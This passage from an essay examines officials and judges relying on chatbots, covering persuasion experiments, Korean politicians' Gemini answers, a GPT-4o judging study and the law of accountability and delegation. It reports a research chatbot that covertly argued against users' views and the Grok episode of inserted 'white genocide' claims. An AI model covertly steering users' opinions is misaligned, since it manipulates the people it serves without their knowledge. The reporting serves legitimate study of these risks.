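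The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance.

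The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

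Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A judge could look up one case that a chatbot cites, but checking 37 claims would take most of an afternoon.

In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system raised average donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for several years.

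Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for an election months away, but it does not help a tenant if the judge signs the eviction order an hour after being persuaded.

These AI systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants had agreed to talk about the topic. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive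 conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error of almost three points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero.

The covert version had few chances to argue for basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to the site, 40% of its users never saw it mention the subject. The rest usually saw only a brief aside, which persuaded them much less than a full conversation would have. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

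An official who asks for advice is closer to the open conversation, because the official has already raised the subject. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare, according to Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. The chatbot has probably not been instructed to change his mind about Medicare. But if its answers favor one side, he gives them his full attention and hears no opponent's reply. Knowing more about a topic offers only modest protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders fell from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

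### Asking the question

How an official asks a question also affects the answer. In October 2026 several South Korean politicians asked Google's Gemini about the same dispute and got answers that suited them. President Lee Jae Myung had invited the heads of two new agencies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to cabinet meetings. Critics said this threatened their independence, since the agencies might have to investigate the government. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese account of Korean press coverage, reports that no prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting in the previous 25 years.

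On 21 October Lee published a post headed "I asked Gemini". The answer he shared called the critics' position sophistry that denied the president's legal authority over the agencies. NewsTomato's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) lists the provisions he cited, including the constitutional article that places executive power in a government headed by the president.

Na Kyung-won, an opposition member of the National Assembly, then asked Gemini herself. The answer she got was that using the president's supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) recounts that she accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Her party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked Gemini whether Lee's suspended criminal trials should resume and reported the reply, "Of course they should resume." The newspaper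 *Chosun Ilbo* asked it whether the agency heads' attendance was right and got the reply that this was uncommon and that in principle they were not among those who attend.

Lee's and Na's answers can both be true. A president may have the legal power to bring investigators into cabinet meetings, and using it may still make them look less independent. Each politician published the answer that supported their side, Lee's on the legal authority and Na's on the risk. They still had to judge which consideration mattered more, which neither answer could settle.

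Lee's office said he had only checked facts about the law, and Lee said he had not needed Gemini to tell him the answer. If so, he delegated no judgment and used Gemini's answer to support his position. Publishing the answer also helped his critics, who could put their own questions to the same chatbot within hours. They could not have done that if he had read the answer privately and told the cabinet that his lawyers saw no problem.

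The episode illustrates framing but does not prove that framing changed the answer. Han points out that chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and some critics argued that they also tailor answers to the user. Separating these causes would require giving one model the same material many times and changing only the request.

### The same case before judges and a model

In *Judge AI* (2026), the law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Saran compared a model with human judges. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The main legal issue was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

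The case came in four versions. In two, the judges received an earlier ruling that no such proof was necessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. In the other two, they received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversing the conviction. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the court. His attitude was not supposed to affect the legal question. Posner and Saran gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times.

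| Defendant | Precedent favoured | How much more often the model upheld the conviction than judges did |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 60 points more |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 3 points less |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 4 points less |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 16 points less |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. With a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him, the model upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Overall, the judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. The model followed precedent more closely, but it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent favoured reversing them.

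This is a serious argument for relying on a model. Most people would say that a defendant's appeal on a point of law should not depend on whether the judge likes him. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a losing defendant could not have challenged its influence. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, which the model never did. The judges had only an hour, but judges in real courts are often short of time too.

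Posner and Saran do not think the model was the better judge. They find it implausible that law students judge better than professionals, and the model decided much as students had in another run of the experiment. But students might apply a single precedent more faithfully and still be worse at almost everything else a judge does, so this objection is not decisive. A stronger objection is that the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. A judge who thought it led to an unjust result was allowed to depart from it, and the public may want judges who can do that.

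Whichever view is right, replacing the judges with the model would have changed who won. The sympathetic defendant facing an unfavourable precedent had about a 60% chance of winning with the judges and no chance with GPT-4o. The 60% figure is rough because only about eight judges decided each version.

The choice of model also matters. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 of these runs the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1, which in one of them tended to decide against the precedent. Some newer models also responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. But they report that those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full, so a difference between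 the models seems a more likely explanation.

All these models are now well behind the best available. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the newer GPT-5 to repeat a different experiment, originally run on professional judges. Those judges also paid little attention to the law, but neither they nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party. Whether judges favour sympathetic defendants may therefore depend on the case.

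Posner and Saran also varied the request, and their results are much better evidence of framing effects than the Korean dispute. When they asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, its answer was 18 for three of the versions and 17 for the fourth, so precedent made almost no difference. When they told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, and precedent no longer had one either. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely than it had as a judge. A busy judge might treat "How would you decide this?", "What would most judges do?" and "Was the court below right?" as the same question.

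Other changes to the request altered only the model's explanation. In the case of the sympathetic defendant with the unfavourable precedent, the researchers asked the model to decide according to each of five judicial philosophies, and it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal realist, who considers a decision's practical and moral consequences, it gave practical and moral reasons for the same result. A judge who adopted those reasons would be publishing considerations that had apparently not affected the decision.

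### How a model differs from a clerk

Judges have long accepted influence from their clerks, whose politics change perhaps two in every hundred Supreme Court votes. An AI adviser with the same amount of influence could still be worse, because judges control their clerks in ways they do not control a model.

A judge selects clerks personally, often after reading their work and interviewing them, and usually has some idea of their politics. Supreme Court justices used this knowledge to discount advice from the clerks of ideologically distant colleagues. A judge who uses a chatbot chooses at most from a short list that the court's administrators have approved. The model's leanings come from training the judge had no part in and may vary by subject, so the judge doesn't know when to discount its advice.

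Clerks also have reasons to be loyal. They work beside the judge, depend on the judge for a reference and can lose their job. These pressures do not always work, as the errors in Judge Wingate's order show, but they give the judge some power over the person who did the work. A judge has no such power over a model, which has no career to protect. One advantage is that a model also has no ambition to shape famous cases, where clerks seem to have the most influence.

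The company that runs a model can change its answers after a court has adopted it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Those claims were easy to notice, but a change in how a model describes landlords' duties would be much harder to spot. A judge who tested a chatbot carefully in March might be using a different version in June. The covert experiment suggests that a company would struggle to secretly persuade people on a subject they rarely discuss, but a housing judge asks about landlords every day. Outsiders could detect such a change by regularly asking the model the same questions and comparing the answers.

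A clerk who reads a sealed file has a duty not to discuss it, but a judge who pastes the file into a public chatbot sends a copy outside the court to a company that owes the parties no such duty. Courts can reduce this risk by buying a version that keeps data within their own systems. A chatbot may also leave a fuller record than a conversation with a clerk would. Such a record is how the public learned what Kingsland's city manager had typed.

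Clerks also vary more than AI advisers do. They went to different schools, notice different things and make different mistakes, and a judge can hire one who will disagree. A thousand judges who use the same model have, in effect, the same clerk. Some courts may already be moving in this direction. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that the Intermediate Court in Shenzhen, China, has integrated language models into its handling of almost all civil and commercial cases.

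### One model, many officials

Suppose 1,000 judges each decide one eviction, and an adviser shifts the chance of eviction in every case. Some shifts favour the landlord and others favour the tenant. Each shift has variance s², so s is the size of a typical shift, and any two shifts have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing that one judge's adviser leaned towards the landlord does not help predict how the others leaned. If r is 0.5, half of the variance comes from a lean that all the advisers share.

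The average shift is the sum of the n individual shifts divided by n. The variance of the sum has two parts. Each shift contributes its own variance, which gives n × s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × s². Dividing the total by n² gives

*variance of the average shift = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

With n = 1,000 and r = 0, this is s² ÷ 1,000. With r = 0.5, it is 0.5005 × s², about 500 times as much. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of the average shift. If a typical shift in one case is 10 percentage points, the results are as follows:

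| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average | Typical average shift | Extra or fewer evictions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 × s² | 0.3 points | About 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 × s² | 1.0 points | About 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005 × s² | 7.1 points | About 71 |

When advisers err independently, their errors nearly cancel out across tenants as a group, though a tenant may still be unlucky in the adviser her judge uses. Errors add up if the advisers share a lean, and having more judges barely helps, because the variance of the average shift can never fall below r × s², where r is the correlation between advisers' errors and s is their standard deviation. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the typical average shift compared with independent advisers.

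These values of r are illustrations, since no one has measured the true one. Human clerks' advice is also correlated. Most of the former Supreme Court clerks in Peppers and Zorn's survey had leaned the same way politically, so they probably shared some mistakes. Judges who use the same model will not all receive the same advice, because they phrase questions differently, and they will sometimes reject the advice they get. Still, a single model very likely produces more closely correlated advice than a thousand clerks do.

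Correlation also has benefits. Two tenants whose cases have the same facts should get the same result, and a shared model could make that more likely. If someone discovers that the model is wrong about the law on heating repairs, its developer can correct the error for every judge at once, whereas a thousand clerks would have to be corrected individually.

The error is hard to discover. Courts often notice a mistake because another judge decided a similar case differently, which is less likely if every judge had the same advice. Appeals also become a weaker check. With three appeal judges, the variance of the average shift is a third of s² if their advisers are independent, but two-thirds of s² if r is 0.5. If the appeal judges also use the model that advised the trial judge, they may find its mistake as convincing as the trial judge did.

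### When the adviser knows more than the reviewer

The usual safeguard is for a human to review the model's work. But a reviewer can recognise an error only by comparing the output with something else, such as the file, a statute or their own knowledge. As the model's output comes to draw on more knowledge than the reviewer has, its errors become rarer and harder to see, and a larger share of the reviewer's objections are mistaken.

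Human review can improve decisions when an adviser is often wrong but make them worse when the adviser is more accurate. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 60% of an adviser's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. If the adviser is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and introduces 40. If a better adviser is wrong in only 40 cases, the same reviewer corrects 24 errors and introduces 48, so the decisions would be more accurate without the review. A reviewer who notices this will sensibly start to defer, and the adviser's remaining errors will then go unchecked. In practice, a better model's errors are probably also subtler, so the reviewer would catch fewer than 60% of them.

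Research on risk scores suggests that human review works best when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm by overriding it. These judges appeared to make good use of details in the case reports that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges whose overrides made decisions worse were more likely to jail defendants for having an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

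A judge who has heard the tenant testify still has information from the hearing, but loses that advantage over a model if the model receives a transcript and the whole file while the judge reads only the model's summary. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that people can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to be sceptical. This could help judges spend their limited time on the doubtful cases, although a model that never received a relevant page of the file might still show little uncertainty about the tenant.

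The example also assumes that each case has a right answer, which is true of a citation but not of every judgment. A model may draw on every ruling on "reasonable time" and predict accurately what most judges would say about seven weeks without heating, but the law still requires this judge to decide whether that was too long. Deferring to the model because it has more information would make sense if the judge's job were to predict the answer rather than decide it.

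## How hidden reliance shifts accountability

A tenant who loses her home because a judge adopted a chatbot's answer still receives a signed order with reasons, and she can still appeal. Every stage of accountability that Bovens describes (explanation, questioning, a verdict and possible consequences) is still formally available to her, but each works less well if neither she nor the appeal court knows that the judge used a chatbot.

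### What goes wrong at each stage

Suppose the judge reads a chatbot's summary that omits page 87, decides that the tenant invented the text message, and asks the chatbot to draft reasons for evicting her. The draft relies on a different ground, that seven weeks was a reasonable time for the repair, and the judge signs it. The tenant's lawyer will then spend the appeal arguing about how long the repair should have taken, and the appeal court will never consider the judge's belief that the tenant lied, which decided the case.

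Judges can give misleading reasons even without AI. In the earlier experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with a model, none of the human judges mentioned sympathy for the defendant, though it seems to have influenced them. But a judge who never saw page 87 could be unable to tell the tenant why she lost, even when answering every question honestly.

Courts distrust reasons that officials supply after a decision. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that an official who had to give reasons at the time ordinarily cannot change or expand them later, because of the worry that even an honest official will adjust them to fit the legal challenge. Chatbots largely defeat this safeguard, because an official who has decided for poor reasons can get better ones in seconds and publish them the same day.

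People can question a decision only if they know there is something to ask about. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The law let a junior minister sign, but only if it appeared to the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister in charge, that the person was involved in terrorism. Courts later convicted Adams twice of attempting to escape from lawful custody. Kerr (2020) recounts in *R v Adams* that a government lawyer advised in 1974 that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each case personally. Adams learned of this advice only in 2009, after the government released it under a rule that opens papers after 30 years. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the order was invalid and the convictions unlawful.

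The order had always carried the junior minister's signature, but Adams did not know that this mattered, or that the Secretary of State had probably never looked at his case. An order that a chatbot helped to write has no signature to show the chatbot's involvement.

If the forum does reach a verdict, it may be judging a decision the official never made. Appeal judges who read that a trial judge disbelieved the tenant will assume the judge weighed the tenant's evidence, and will hesitate to interfere. Kingsland's councillors probably made a similar assumption about the data centre ordinance.

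Responsibility for the consequences is even harder to assign. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. In the eviction case, the judge signed the order, a clerk may have typed the request, an administrator approved the program and a company trained the model. Thompson argued that individuals should still be judged by what they did and what they could have known, which requires finding out who did what. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

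Blame may instead fall on whoever worked most directly with the AI system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system's reputation, even if they had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a valve.

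The letters from Judges Neals and Wingate traced their errors to junior staff, an intern and a law clerk. Neither case exactly fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, since the intern and the clerk used the tools themselves and both judges also changed their procedures. Still, a clerk does not decide how many people check an order before it goes out. A judge can end up in the crumple zone too. If a court's administration supplied AI summaries and set a caseload that left no time to read the files, the judge who missed page 87 would take the blame for the administration's staffing decision.

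### The duty to decide in person

American law on hidden reliance began with a dispute over the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture set in 1933 for agencies that sold livestock on commission at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary heard the oral arguments, but the Secretary signed the findings. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to department staff.

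The trial court refused to consider the allegation, but in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the US Supreme Court sent the case back and ordered it to do so, writing that "the one who decides must hear." The person making the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence behind them, though the Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. Assistants could gather, sift and analyse the evidence, and the arguments could be in writing. The Secretary's order mentioned "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat this as conclusive, because otherwise an official could satisfy the law merely by claiming to have obeyed it.

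A judge or administrator holding such a hearing could therefore probably use an AI adviser to sift the evidence. Reading only the adviser's summary would be much harder to defend, though the Court didn't say how much of the record is enough. The ruling also has limited reach because it concerned a statute that required something like a trial, which the Court contrasted with ordinary executive action. A legislator who votes on an unread bill, or a mayor who signs an AI-written grant letter, does not breach the duty in *Morgan*.

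Two years later, when the dispute returned, the US Supreme Court held the order void. Subordinates had prepared the findings and discussed them privately with the Secretary, and the agencies had not seen them before the order came out. The subordinates had also argued the government's side of the case, so the Secretary had in effect conferred with one party behind the other's back. The ruling seems a strong precedent against secret AI drafts, since a party can't answer a document it has never seen, though a court could distinguish a chatbot because it is not the tenant's opponent.

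The Secretary then reopened the proceedings and issued a new order. The agencies challenged that too, and this time the trial court let them question him in person about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The questioning revealed only that he had handled the enormous record much as judges do. In *United States et al. v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court's fourth ruling in the eleven-year dispute, the justices held that the trial court should never have allowed the questioning. They compared the Secretary to a judge and said that such questioning of a judge "would be destructive of judicial responsibility".

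The 1936 ruling gives a losing party the right to an official who has considered the evidence, but under the 1941 ruling she loses the most obvious way to prove that the official did not. The Court later allowed a narrow exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), for cases with a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The restriction is reasonable, because few judges would want to decide an unpopular case if every losing party could cross-examine them. But the tenant needs evidence that the chatbot was used before she can ask about it, and asking is the most obvious way to get that evidence.

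It is unclear whether the same protection would cover a chatbot's log. The log is a document that predates the decision, and a court could examine it without making the judge testify. But a request such as "give me the best argument for evicting her" reveals a good deal about the judge's thinking, which the 1941 ruling protects.

British law is more permissive by default. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company argued that a wartime order requisitioning its factory was invalid because a civil servant had made the decision for the minister. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In a passage Kerr quotes, Lord Greene observed that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Department officials can normally exercise the minister's powers, and the minister answers for what they do.

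The Adams case showed that the *Carltona* principle has limits. Kerr preferred to consider the statute's framework and wording and the seriousness of the consequences, without presuming that the principle applies. Workload also mattered. Judges had earlier allowed junior ministers to decide how long life prisoners must serve before being considered for release, partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990. A later Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, however, had managed to consider every detention order personally. The Adams ruling was controversial, and according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament’s reversal of the Supreme Court’s judgment in R v Adams*, Parliament passed provisions in 2023 designed to reverse it retrospectively.

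A minister might argue that a chatbot is the modern equivalent of the civil servant in *Carltona*. The argument from workload carries over, but the argument from responsibility carries over less well. One reason the judges gave for trusting junior ministers with life sentences was that they too are answerable to Parliament, and a parliamentary committee cannot usefully summon a model. Sales warns that nobody can assume the principle extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows delegation to a machine.

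Sales is less troubled by officials who use AI as an aid. English courts have long accepted that officials may take advice provided the adviser does not dictate the decision, and have objected when a minister rubber-stamped the advice. On this view, AI-assisted decisions could be lawful if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. A judge who skipped page 87 would not meet the last condition. The tenant would still have to discover that the judge had skipped it, and courts hearing judicial reviews do not ordinarily order officials to hand over documents. They rely instead on a duty of candour, which requires public bodies to explain the relevant facts themselves. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted at the end of that year that the UK had no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the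 state, and that there were doubts about whether judicial review was adequate for them.

### When judges copy

Judges copied other people's writing long before chatbots existed, usually from the lawyers in the case. Courts dislike the practice but seldom overturn a decision because of it.

The US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) concerned a schoolteacher, the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programmes. The trial judge ruled that she had lost the job because of her sex. He set out the main findings in a short memorandum and asked the teacher's lawyer to draft detailed ones. The city objected to the draft at length before the judge issued a final version. An appeal court thought this procedure called for closer scrutiny than usual, and reversed the decision.

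In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's ruling. In the opinion, available on FindLaw, the justices criticise judges who adopt the winning side's findings word for word. But they see no reason to doubt that these findings were the judge's own, because the judge had supplied the framework, the city had been able to reply, and the final version differed considerably from the draft. Later courts have gone further. A 1997 appeal ruling, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, cites *Anderson* for the view that even word-for-word adoption is not in itself grounds for reversal.

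The copying was much more extensive in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. The judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's closing submissions without acknowledgement. An appeal court ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that the judge had thought independently.

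The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Courts presume that judges have done their job, and anyone who says otherwise needs cogent evidence. Courts set aside a judgment for copying only if the copying would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not consider the issues independently and impartially. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces much of the court's reasoning. The justices wrote that acknowledging a source does not show whether the judge thought about the copied passage, and that appeal judges may borrow paragraphs from "a helpful law clerk" as well as from each other.

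The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments and changed the damages they asked for. *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (2013), by the law firm Bennett Jones, credits these rejections and changes with saving the judgment, and treats copied mistakes as a possible sign that a judge was not thinking. The Supreme Court accepted that the judge had thought about the case, but it found serious errors in the result and cleared four of the five defendants.

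Other courts have been stricter. In a 2012 case described by ABlawg (2012), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, an Alberta appeal court ordered a new hearing after a judge had pasted together excerpts from both sides' written arguments. In a 2013 English case that a reader quotes on Slaw, Sir Stephen Sedley called judicial cutting and pasting unacceptable. He thought the main purpose of a judgment is arguably to explain to the losers why they lost, and that simply adopting the winner's submissions fails to do this.

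If courts treated AI text like a party's draft, a judge who first decided the case and then heavily revised a chatbot's draft would be safe under both *Anderson* and *Cojocaru*, which seems right. A judge who signed the draft unread would fail the Canadian test in *Cojocaru*, but only if someone could prove that the judge hadn't read it.

Reliance on a chatbot is harder to prove than copying from a party's submissions. In *Cojocaru* the defendants could compare the judgment with the family's submissions and count the copied paragraphs. Sedley remarked that technology had made copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate". Copying a chatbot's draft is also seductively easy, but the draft is not in the court file for anyone to compare. The losing side also cannot object to the draft beforehand, whereas the city could in *Anderson*. Invented citations sometimes expose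 a careless judge, but better models produce fewer of them, so a judge who signs clean drafts unread may look more diligent than one who thinks hard but writes badly.

In another respect, copying a chatbot is less worrying than copying a party, because a model has no stake in the case, whereas the family's lawyers in *Cojocaru* wanted to win. But a judge knows that a lawyer's draft is partisan and can read it with suspicion. Disclosure also matters more for AI than the Canadian ruling on acknowledgement suggests. A footnote crediting a chatbot would not prove that the judge had thought about the text, but the tenant would know to look for what the chatbot had left out.

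### The signature defence

Many officials would say that none of this should concern the public. Their argument has four steps:

1. The official signs the text and so accepts responsibility for all of it.
2. People with a right to challenge the decision can read the text and attack anything wrong with it.
3. A reviewer can correct a mistake without knowing who made it, and a text without mistakes does no harm whoever wrote it.
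4. The origin of the text is therefore irrelevant.

This argument has considerable merit. The Supreme Court of Canada decided that the copying in *Cojocaru* was no reason to set the judgment aside, then corrected the judgment's errors on their merits. The Fifth Circuit cancelled Judge Wingate's injunction and reassigned the case without establishing exactly what the AI tool had contributed. The argument also treats AI as courts have long treated law clerks, and it spares officials an inquiry into their working habits whenever someone loses.

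Hidden reliance weakens accountability least on pure questions of law. If the judge in a tenant's case adopts a chatbot's mistaken view of what "reasonable time" means, an appeal court can decide the question afresh, so the tenant loses little by not knowing that the mistake came from a chatbot. She has still paid for an appeal and perhaps moved out of her home in the meantime, but the same would be true if the mistake had been the judge's own.

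An official's signature identifies someone to blame for a decision, but it doesn't show that the official weighed the evidence. In the 1936 *Morgan* case, the government argued that courts need only check whether the evidence supports an official's findings. The US Supreme Court replied that courts treat those findings as conclusive on the assumption that the official has "conscientiously reached" them from the evidence. If that assumption is false, courts lose this reason for treating the findings as conclusive.

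The second and third steps depend on how much a reviewer actually reviews. Findings about witnesses are a hard case for the defence, as *Anderson* shows. The teacher said the committee had asked her, and none of the men, whether her spouse approved of her taking the job. The committee's only female member agreed, but admitted making a "comment" to the successful candidate about his new wife. If the comment was a serious question, the city had treated the two candidates alike. The trial judge, who heard her testify, decided it was a joke, but the appeal court read the transcript and decided it was not. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge because her tone of voice, which the transcript could not convey, might have settled the matter.

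A chatbot working from the transcript, like the appeal court, would not have heard the witness. If the trial judge had adopted its reading, the appeal court would have given the finding the extra deference due to someone who heard the witness and relied on what they heard. A model given a recording could take tone into account, but the appeal judges could then play the recording too and would have less reason to defer to anyone.

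The Court in *Anderson* also justified deference on the grounds that trial judges are experienced in finding facts, and that repeating their work would take up judicial time for little gain in accuracy. If AI-assisted findings proved more accurate than unassisted ones, the second reason would support deferring to them. But that would mean trusting the AI system, and courts could not justify trusting a system they did not know about.

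Sentencing raises a different problem. In a hypothetical case, the law allows two to six years in prison for an offence, and the judge would have given three without advice. A chatbot recommends five years with sensible reasons, and the judge adopts both. An appeal court that asks only whether the sentence is within a reasonable range would uphold either sentence. The chatbot has added two years to someone's sentence, but a reader of the judgment would find no mistake in it.

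Judicial review of executive decisions works in a similar way. Courts look for an unfair procedure, a breach of legal limits or a result outside the range of reasonable responses and, as Sales explains, typically do not reconsider the merits. An official who lets someone else exercise a discretion breaks the rules, so the person affected has a remedy in principle. But they can use it only if they know about the adviser, and that knowledge is irrelevant under the signature defence.

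Many political choices cannot be appealed. No court will tell a council whether to spend money on libraries or road repairs, as long as the council stays within its powers. It is mainly voters who hold politicians to account for these choices, and they judge the politician as well as the policy, because the next crisis will raise questions that no manifesto covered. A mayor's explanation for choosing the libraries is evidence of how the mayor thinks. If a chatbot made the choice and wrote the explanation, it is evidence of how the chatbot responds to such questions instead.

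A defender of hidden reliance can argue that voters mostly care about results, and that politicians have always read out other people's words. This is persuasive for a measure as narrow as Porto Alegre's rule on stolen water meters, but less so for a budget, where voters elected the mayor mostly to choose among reasonable options.

### One wrong ruling, produced in four ways

Suppose the judge orders the eviction because "the tenant gave no notice of the defect", but page 87 shows that the message arrived. The same wrong finding could end up in the order, word for word, in four ways. The judge may have worked alone and overlooked the page. A clerk may have left it out of a memo, the landlord's lawyer may have left it out of a proposed order that the judge signed, or a chatbot may have left it out of a draft that the judge did not disclose.

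| Source of the error | Who could answer questions | What record exists | What remedy the tenant has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge, but normally only through the written reasons | The file, the transcript and the order | An appeal against the finding |
| Law clerk | The clerk, but usually only to the judge | A memo and drafts, normally confidential | An appeal against the finding |
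| Landlord's draft | The landlord's lawyer, in open court | The draft itself, if the lawyer filed it | An appeal against the finding, or a claim that the process was unfair |
| Undisclosed AI | The judge, if anybody suspects | A chat log, if the judge or the company kept it | An appeal against the finding; a claim of unfair process only if the use comes to light |

Because page 87 plainly contradicts the finding, the tenant should win her appeal in all four versions. The signature defence works in cases like this, but not when page 87 is less clear. If the photograph showed that she sent the message but not whether it arrived, and the order depended on whether the judge believed her, an appeal court would probably defer to the judge in every version. She would then need to show that the judge had not really considered her evidence. Only the landlord's draft would help her do that, because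 she could point to the paragraphs the judge had copied from it and the page that neither text mentions.

The clerk and the chatbot look almost the same to the tenant, and a judge could fairly ask why AI should attract more suspicion. One difference is that the judge can ask the clerk what happened to page 87, and the clerk may remember skipping the photographs to save time. If the judge asks the chatbot, it will generate a new answer, which may be plausible but unrelated to why the page was missing. The judge can also discipline the clerk, and a court can sanction a lawyer who misled it, but neither can punish a model.

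The chatbot's only possible advantage over the clerk is its log. A complete log would show what the judge uploaded, what the judge asked for and how much of the answer went into the order. An appeal court could use it to tell whether the judge had decided the case before drafting the order, but this would help the tenant only if someone knew to look for the log.

The four versions also differ in how they affect other tenants. A judge who discovers that a clerk has been skipping photographs can check that clerk's files for the year. If someone discovers that a widely used model does the same, the courts would need a list of the orders it helped write, which they won't have where judges did not disclose using it.

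## What officials must disclose about their advisers

A tenant can challenge how her judge used a chatbot only if she knows about it, and few rules require the judge to tell her. Most of the law on officials' advisers predates chatbots. It generally keeps the work of an official's own staff private and makes outsiders' advice public, and a commercial chatbot does not fit clearly into either category.

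### Staff

In the United States, the code of conduct for federal court employees forbids law clerks to reveal confidential information from their work, even after they leave. A judge who is unsure about the tenant's text message needs to be able to try out a weak argument on a clerk without the landlord's lawyer quoting it on appeal. Secrecy also stops people from profiting from a leaked draft, for instance by trading a company's shares before the ruling comes out. The clerk's opinion also has no legal force, since the judge alone answers for the order. American judges treat their working papers as their own property, so researchers could study Justice Blackmun's bench memos only because he left them to the Library of Congress.

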